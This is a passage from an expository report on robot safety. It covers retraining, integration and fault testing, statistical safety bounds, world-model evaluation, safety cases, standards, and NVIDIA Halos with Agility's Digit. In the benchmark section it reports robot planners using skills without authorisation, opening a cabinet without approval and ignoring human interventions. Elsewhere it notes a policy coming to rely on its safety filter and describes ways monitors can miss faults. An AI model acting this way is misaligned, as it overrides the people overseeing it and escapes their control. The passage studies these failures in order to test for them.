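Corrections were still essential, because a policy that almost always fails has few successes to copy. But on the three hardest tasks, corrections from a single robot could leave the policy worse than demonstrations alone, possibly because the policy adapted to one robot and one operator. With larger fleets, corrections stopped helping on two of those tasks and became less effective on the third. The researchers suggest the operators may have had more robots than they could watch. In the final stage, learning from only eight robots made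 two of the policies worse than before.

These were separate policies for separate tasks, on a single model of robot. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) trained one policy for eight tasks on 16 robots, using the robots' own runs and people's interventions, and reached an average success rate of 95%. People are also still needed. During an eight-hour run, all 96 robots stopped for an hour while the operators had lunch.

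### What retraining does to the other parts

Engineers calibrate monitors, filters and thresholds for a particular policy, so these can work less well when the policy improves. Park and colleagues' detector, for example, takes the policy's internal activations as its input. Retraining changes those activations even when the robot moves as before, so the old alarm threshold may no longer be right. Yuan and colleagues recalibrate their system after every round of learning because the updated policy proposes different actions. The threshold may also need to change because an alarm is less likely to indicate a real failure when the policy fails less often.

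Retraining can also make mistakes permanent if nobody notices them. If the robot puts the milk on a power strip and nothing happens, the operator will probably label the run a success, and training on successful runs will then make the policy more likely to repeat the mistake. Amin and colleagues' results show how closely training follows the label. When they counted a T-shirt as folded only if its collar faced up, two rounds of practice raised success to 97%. If the operators had ignored the collar, their labels would not have trained the policy to fold the shirt with the collar up.

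A policy may also come to rely on its safeguards, as did one of the navigation policies that Yang and colleagues trained behind a safety filter. Learning from a robot's own runs could have the same effect if the robot records the commands that the policy requested rather than those it executed. If the filter slowed the arm, for example, the policy would learn to keep requesting the dangerous speed. *Learning from Fleet Experience* avoids this by recording the executed commands.

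When a robot and a person succeed together, it is easy to overlook how much the robot relied on the person. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, the pair completed every task, so the researchers also tested the policy alone. The amount of human help is also an imperfect measure of progress. In *ARMADA* (2025), the share of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points over two rounds of training, compared with 8.8 for the older system from *Robot Learning on the Job*. But *ARMADA* needed more help at the start, so it had more room for a reduction. Operators can also intervene less because they have stopped paying attention.

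After an update, engineers should therefore recheck at least these parts:

| Part | What may have changed | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | It may have lost old skills or become slower | Success and speed on old and new tasks, without human help |
| Runtime monitor | Its inputs and the failure rate | The threshold, using new successful runs, and detection of new failures |
| Rule for asking | The policy's options and their scores | How often the right option survives, and how often the robot asks |
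| Safety filter | The policy may rely on it or reach new states | How often it intervenes, and how the policy behaves without it in simulation |
| World model | New movements may be unlike its training data | Its predictions against the results of the new policy's runs |
| Symbolic plan | A skill may end in a different state | Whether each skill still has its stated effects |
| Semantic review | The robot may take new routes | Known hazards, including ones that caused no harm during training |

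Judging the policy itself also takes more than one score. When Amin and colleagues retrained their box-assembling robot, its success rate rose after the first round but it completed fewer boxes per hour. Its output doubled only after the second round. Yuan and colleagues found that it was hard to preserve the original abilities of policies retrained with the two older correction schemes, such as using both holes for the block. To protect their own policy, they left it unchanged, trained a small network to adjust its actions, and applied the adjustment to only half of the proposals.

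Rechecking is hardest when the policy changes continuously. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, robots receive new versions while training continues, so two robots may be running different versions at the same time. That is acceptable in a supervised training hall. In homes, a company would do better to collect experience continuously but release updates only occasionally, after the checks. It would also keep the previous policy and its thresholds so it can restore both.

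## Testing the assembled robot and arguing that it is safe

A company can recheck every part of its kitchen robot after an update and still ship a dangerous machine, because some faults appear only when the parts work together. An assessor therefore has to test the robot as people will use it, with its real computers, cables and delays, and then work out how much the results prove about its safety.

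### Parts that pass alone and fail together

Suppose the planner sends a command to release a cup of milk on the table, but a busy network delivers it two seconds late. By then the arm is moving the cup out of a child's reach, so the gripper drops it and the milk spills, even though the planner and gripper both worked correctly. Engineers can prevent this by giving every command an expiry time, measured from when the camera took the image the command was based on. To test this protection, they deliberately delay messages by, for example, 50, 200 and 1,000 milliseconds. The robot passes if it discards every expired command and holds the cup level until an unexpired one arrives.

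Expiry times work only if the computers agree on the time. If the camera's clock runs 100 milliseconds ahead of the controller's, every image seems 100 milliseconds newer than it is. A person and an arm approaching each other at 2.5 metres per second cover 25 centimetres in that time, which is more than a 20-centimetre safety margin. A test bench where all the parts share one clock would not reveal the problem. Engineers should set one clock wrong by a known amount, in both directions, and let it drift slowly as well. The robot should detect the disagreement well before it reaches 80 milliseconds, when the error would use up the margin.

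Two safeguards can also trigger each other. If someone is standing at the worktop, the safety filter slows the arm. The progress monitor may then raise an alarm because the task is taking too long, and the fallback controller pulls the arm back. Once the arm is clear, the policy resumes and moves it toward the person, and the filter slows it again. The robot could repeat this cycle while holding a full cup for as long as the person stays there. Engineers can test for this by leaving a mannequin at the edge of the slow zone for ten minutes and counting how often control passes between the policy and the fallback controller. If control keeps switching, they can pause the monitor's timer whenever the filter is active.

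Testing the policy and the filter separately also cannot show how well the policy works after the filter pushes the arm into positions that no demonstration covered, because the policy never reaches those positions when it runs alone. Engineers can record the robot's state each time the filter stops intervening, then start the policy from those states in simulation. If the policy succeeds in 95% of attempts from ordinary starting states but only 60% from the recorded ones, it probably needs more demonstrations that start from states like those recorded.

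### Switching parts off and injecting faults

Engineers can learn what each part contributes by switching off one part at a time. If the two safeguards at the worktop are triggering each other, switching off either one should stop the repeated retreats. Engineers should run these tests in simulation or with a mannequin, since the robot is less safe with a part switched off.

Switching off one part at a time can mislead engineers when safeguards overlap. If two checks both catch the power strip, removing either one changes nothing, and an engineer might conclude that the robot needs neither. Engineers should therefore also switch off parts in pairs. With seven parts, this adds 21 configurations to the original seven.

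Fault injection means breaking something on purpose while the robot works, for example by freezing a camera image, dropping messages or crashing the main computer. Feng and colleagues suggest measuring how often the fallback routine succeeds after an injected fault and how long it takes. A crash that is harmless while the gripper is empty may do harm halfway through pouring, so engineers should repeat each fault at the riskiest moments of the task.

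### What a run of clean trials proves

Suppose a robot causes no harm in $n$ independent trials. If the true chance of harm per trial is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A run of 300 trials without harm is compatible with harm in up to 1% of tasks, and 3,000 such trials reduce the bound to 0.1%. A robot that does 50 tasks a day would complete 3,000 in two months, but it would need about 164 years for the three million required to reach a bound of one in a million. If one trial does cause harm, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$.

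The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. If 3,000 trials consist of 30 kitchen scenes repeated 100 times each, and the danger depends mainly on the scene, the effective number is closer to 30 and the bound is about 10%. A robot that has been fixed after a failure is a different robot, so engineers should not add its trials to the old total unless they can argue that the fix affected nothing else.

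Real operating records have the same limits. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports more than 65,000 hours of operation for robots made by Agility Robotics, whose humanoid, Digit, moves plastic bins in warehouses and factories. Even if nobody was hurt in that time, the true rate could still be one injury per 22,000 hours. A fleet of 100 robots working around the clock would accumulate that many hours in about nine days. Those Digits also had to work behind barriers, so their record is very weak evidence about robots that work without barriers.

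### Misses that share a cause

Suppose two safeguards each miss one hazard in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same hazard once in a million. If a tenth of the misses have a shared cause, such as steam on a camera that both use, the shared cause alone defeats both safeguards once in 10,000 hazards. With $p$ for each safeguard's miss rate and $\beta$ for the share of misses with a common cause, the chance that both miss is

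$$\beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2 = 0.0001 + 0.00000081.$$

Almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, so a third safeguard that used the same steamed-up camera would barely help.

Engineers can directly estimate the share of one safeguard's misses that the other also misses by collecting hazards the first missed and testing the second on them. If the second catches all 30, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 10% for that share. If the first safeguard misses 1 hazard in 1,000, collecting 30 natural misses would take about 30,000 hazards. Engineers can produce misses faster by creating glare, steam or clutter, but the results then depend on whether those conditions are the ones that cause misses in real kitchens.

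### Simulators and learned world models

Millions of trials are practical only in simulation. In a conventional simulator, people have to build a model of every object, and soft objects and liquids are hard to simulate accurately. A learned world model can instead generate the scene as video.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind. They trained the video generator Veo 2 further on robot recordings to predict the images that would follow from an image of the scene and a sequence of robot positions. It generates the views of all four cameras together. The policy chooses its next actions from the generated images, the video model generates the result, and the cycle continues for eight seconds. People then judge whether the robot succeeded.

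The researchers compared the simulated results with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot. On familiar tasks, the video model ranked eight versions of the policy accurately, and versions that did better in the videos also tended to do better in reality. But the success rates in the videos were lower than the real ones.

They also used an image editor to add unfamiliar objects or change the background, then recreated the edited scenes with real props. For the version that had performed best on familiar tasks, the video model correctly predicted that extra objects would reduce its success rate the least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates across these changes was 0.86. The ranking error was 0.06. This error is the largest real difference in success rate among the pairs that the model put in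 the wrong order, found for each type of change and then averaged, so the misorderings typically involved small differences. The model ranked policies less accurately on unfamiliar objects, because all the policies did badly.

The videos also revealed dangerous behaviour. The policy touched a person's hand near a red block when given the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!", and it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it when told to close the laptop. The researchers recreated both situations with props, and the real robot made the same mistakes.

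Developers can therefore use such a model to choose between policy versions and to find dangerous situations worth recreating, but they should not use it to estimate how often the robot will hurt someone. Its low success rates do not make it a cautious guide to safety, because a model that underestimates success can also underestimate harm. It handled contact with small objects poorly, and in one video a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was holding another. Simulated trials without failures put a bound only on the simulator's failure rate, and engineers need matching real trials to find out how that rate compares with the real one.

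To find commands that arrive late or clocks that are wrong, engineers need to test the robot's real computers. They connect the computers to a simulator that supplies the camera images and receives the motor commands. The simulator must keep running while the computers work, because pausing it would hide the delays.

### Testing whether people stay in control

Success rates can also hide permission violations. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot looking for a mug hidden behind another object, possibly in a cabinet that the robot may open only with approval. Two planners both complete the task, but one opens the cabinet without asking, while the other asks first, receives approval after 1.2 seconds, and then opens it.

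*EmbodiedGovBench* measures seven things: whether the robot uses forbidden skills, how it responds to degraded sensors or delays, whether it recovers safely, whether its rules still work in a new setting, whether it remains safe after a software upgrade, how it responds to human intervention, and whether its log is complete. In each test, a program introduces a change partway through the task, then compares a record of the robot's decisions with the correct response.

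The researchers ran 125 scenarios in simulated homes with four planners. About a fifth of the scenarios contained a dilemma, such as two contradictory rules, so no planner could get a perfect score.

| | Task-only planner | SayCan-style planner | Code-writing planner | Planner with added checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, from 0 to 1 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Unauthorised share of skill calls | 34.1% | 4.7% | 34.1% | 0% |
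| Software upgrades detected | 40% | 68% | 40% | 100% |
| Human interventions obeyed | 0% | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| Tasks completed | 89.6% | 89.6% | 88.0% | 69.6% |

The checks made the planner far more obedient, but its task completion rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the task-only planner's. The planner was probably right to leave some tasks unfinished, since a robot that obeys an order to stop does not finish its task. When humans intervened, the planner with checks completed 52% of tasks and the task-only planner completed all of them. The checks helped less after an upgrade. The planner detected every upgrade but scored only 0.32 out of 1 for adapting to it.

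The experiment is good evidence that planners with similar success rates can differ greatly in how well they follow rules, but a buyer can learn little from it about any particular product. The researchers wrote both the rules and the planner that follows them best. The SayCan-style and code-writing planners were simplified imitations of published systems. The paper also gives conflicting figures for how often the code-writing planner detected changed conditions, 40% in one place and 88% in another. All four planners scored almost perfectly on recovery, which Qin and colleagues attribute to the tests being too easy. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that a high score predicts fewer incidents in real use.

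### A safety case for the kitchen robot

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It states a claim, explains why the claim should be true, and gives the evidence for each step. For the kitchen robot, the main claim might be that it can carry cold drinks in one particular kitchen, with one version of its software, without unacceptable risk to the people who live there. Engineers would then divide this into smaller claims:

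| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm stops before it hits someone who walks in | A distance sensor wired to the brakes works without the policy, the cameras or the main computer | The sensor's safety rating, measured stopping distances, and walk-in trials with a mannequin, including some with the main computer switched off | Someone may reach in from outside the sensor's view |
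| The robot does not put milk on a power strip or carry it over one | The planner avoids electrical devices, and a separate detector and program reject unsafe paths | Trials with many kinds of power strip, with each check switched off in turn | The strip may be under a tea towel |
| No single fault causes a dangerous movement | Commands expire, and a fallback controller can hold the cup level | Injected delays, clock errors, frozen images and crashes | Two faults may occur together |
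| The robot stays safe after an update | The company repeats the tests before each release and can restore the old version | Test records for the exact version in use | The household may change the kitchen |

Kim and colleagues distinguish formal guarantees, statistical evidence and empirical evidence. All three can support the claim about walk-ins. A calculation shows that the arm can stop in time if the sensor and brakes work as specified, the sensor's rating covers the chance of a dangerous hardware fault, and trials test whether the calculation matches the real robot.

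Trials alone would fall far short of showing that the robot is safe. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1% per walk-in. If people walk in front of the moving arm 20 times a day, that bound allows an average of one collision every five days. The claim about power strips is even weaker, because it depends mostly on trials with learned models.

People preparing a safety case can also end up collecting only favourable evidence. The company should assign someone outside the design team to look for situations in which each claim is false. If that person covers the power strip with a tea towel and the robot sets the cup on the towel, the company has to narrow the claim, for example by requiring the robot to put drinks only on surfaces it can identify as clear.

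### Which parts can carry a safety rating

A safety rating applies to a particular function, such as stopping the arm when someone presses a button. Performance level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, corresponds to a rate between one dangerous failure per ten million hours and one per million hours. Demonstrating even the higher rate through trials would take three million hours without a failure, or about 340 years for one robot. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of components, the amount of duplication, and how reliably the system detects its own faults. They also follow strict development rules to reduce design errors.

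Emergency stops, safety controllers, some laser scanners and some communication links can carry such ratings today. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* lists several on Digit, including an emergency stop button, a safety controller that meets performance level d, and a stop that keeps the motors powered while the robot slows down, then cuts the power.

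Learned parts usually cannot carry a rating, because engineers have no complete specification to check them against. Engineers can specify the voltage at which a relay must open, but they cannot specify every arrangement of pixels that shows a person. Networks also don't fail at a steady, known rate, as worn components do. A network may miss a crouching child every time the child is lit from behind, and a second copy of the network would make the same mistake.

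A safety-rated computer does not solve this problem, because it can detect a memory fault while running a person detector but cannot make the detector recognise a child. For now, the practical solution is usually to add a simpler, safety-rated part that can stop the robot without relying on the learned one.

### Standards and law

| Document | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
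| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | Current edition published in 2025 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that must balance actively | In development |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in safety functions | Published in 2024, as guidance without binding requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | AI in safety functions | Described as upcoming in June 2026 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines sold in the European Union | Applies from 20 January 2027 |

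ISO 10218 covers factory robots, so it does not settle what a kitchen robot must do. ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, is more relevant. Neither solves the main problem with humanoids, which is that cutting the power can make them fall. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes the company's work on ISO 25785-1, which will cover robots that have to keep their balance. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* estimates that ratification is three to four years away, but it gets the standard's number wrong, so the estimate deserves little weight. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, also considers the standards for humanoids that work without fences far from ready.

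SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap* (2026) reports that the EU law covers machines with "self-evolving behavior", which could include any robot running on a foundation model, but does not clearly define what they must do. The law's list of products that need an outside assessment is narrower and includes self-evolving machine-learning systems that perform safety functions. A network that detects people and stops the arm could therefore need an outside assessment, while a learned policy with a separate conventional stop might not. It is also unclear whether a network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale counts as self-evolving.

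### Halos for Robotics and Digit

NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics on 22 June as a safety system for robots that use AI. It combines the IGX Thor computer, hardware that connects the sensors, the Halos OS safety software, and a laboratory that inspects customers' products. IGX Thor's safety processor has its own power and clock, so it can keep working if the main processor fails. NVIDIA describes this processor as capable of SIL 3, a level that allows less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. "Capable" means engineers can use the processor in a SIL 3 function, but they still have to show that the whole function meets SIL 3.

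One Halos design uses cameras mounted around a workplace, and NVIDIA's example is an autonomous forklift that loads trailers. The forklift's own sensors can wrongly register the trailer walls as obstacles, which makes the forklift crawl or stop. When the external cameras show that the forklift is inside the trailer and nobody is in the loading area, the system temporarily switches off the forklift's onboard protection, then switches it back on when a worker enters.

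This lets the forklift work faster but removes a layer of protection. If the onboard and external systems each miss one worker in 1,000, then under the assumptions above, both would miss the same worker between one time in a million and one time in 10,000. While the onboard protection is off, the chance of missing a worker is one in 1,000.

The software also discards camera events that arrive too late. This prevents the forklift from acting on old information, but a discarded event might be the one reporting that a worker has arrived. A monitor checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike the training data, and switches the onboard protection back on if it finds any. An assessor should test the system by delaying only the arrival event while everything else works normally, because the monitor might then find nothing wrong and leave the onboard protection off.

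Much of Halos had not been fully assessed at the time of the announcement. NVIDIA reports that the certification company TÜV SÜD had inspected the main chip and core software against ISO 26262, a standard for cars. Another certifier, TÜV Rheinland, had inspected the forklift example as a safety concept, but was still checking whether IGX Thor, Halos OS and the sensor hardware were ready for certification. NVIDIA's own laboratory can issue an inspection certificate to a robot maker, but the maker must still get final certification from an outside agency.

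Agility, the first company to use Halos for Robotics, is building IGX Thor and the core software into Digit's system for detecting people. In June, the plan was for NVIDIA's laboratory to inspect Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity before an outside agency gave final certification.

Digit has one outside approval. Agility Robotics' *While others build prototypes, Digit is safely at work* reports that a test laboratory recognised by the US workplace safety regulator approved the robot on a customer's production line. New Market Pitch dates the inspection to November 2025, when Digit still worked behind barriers, so the approval does not show that Digit can work safely without them.

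In September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without barriers. According to Claims Journal, the robot uses new sensors and AI to detect people, and stops or sits down to avoid a collision. Sitting down is a sensible fallback for a robot that could topple over, if it has time and clear space. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) describes Digit 5 as still in development in November. None of these announcements reports that the robot's system for detecting people has been certified, which would be necessary for it to replace barriers.
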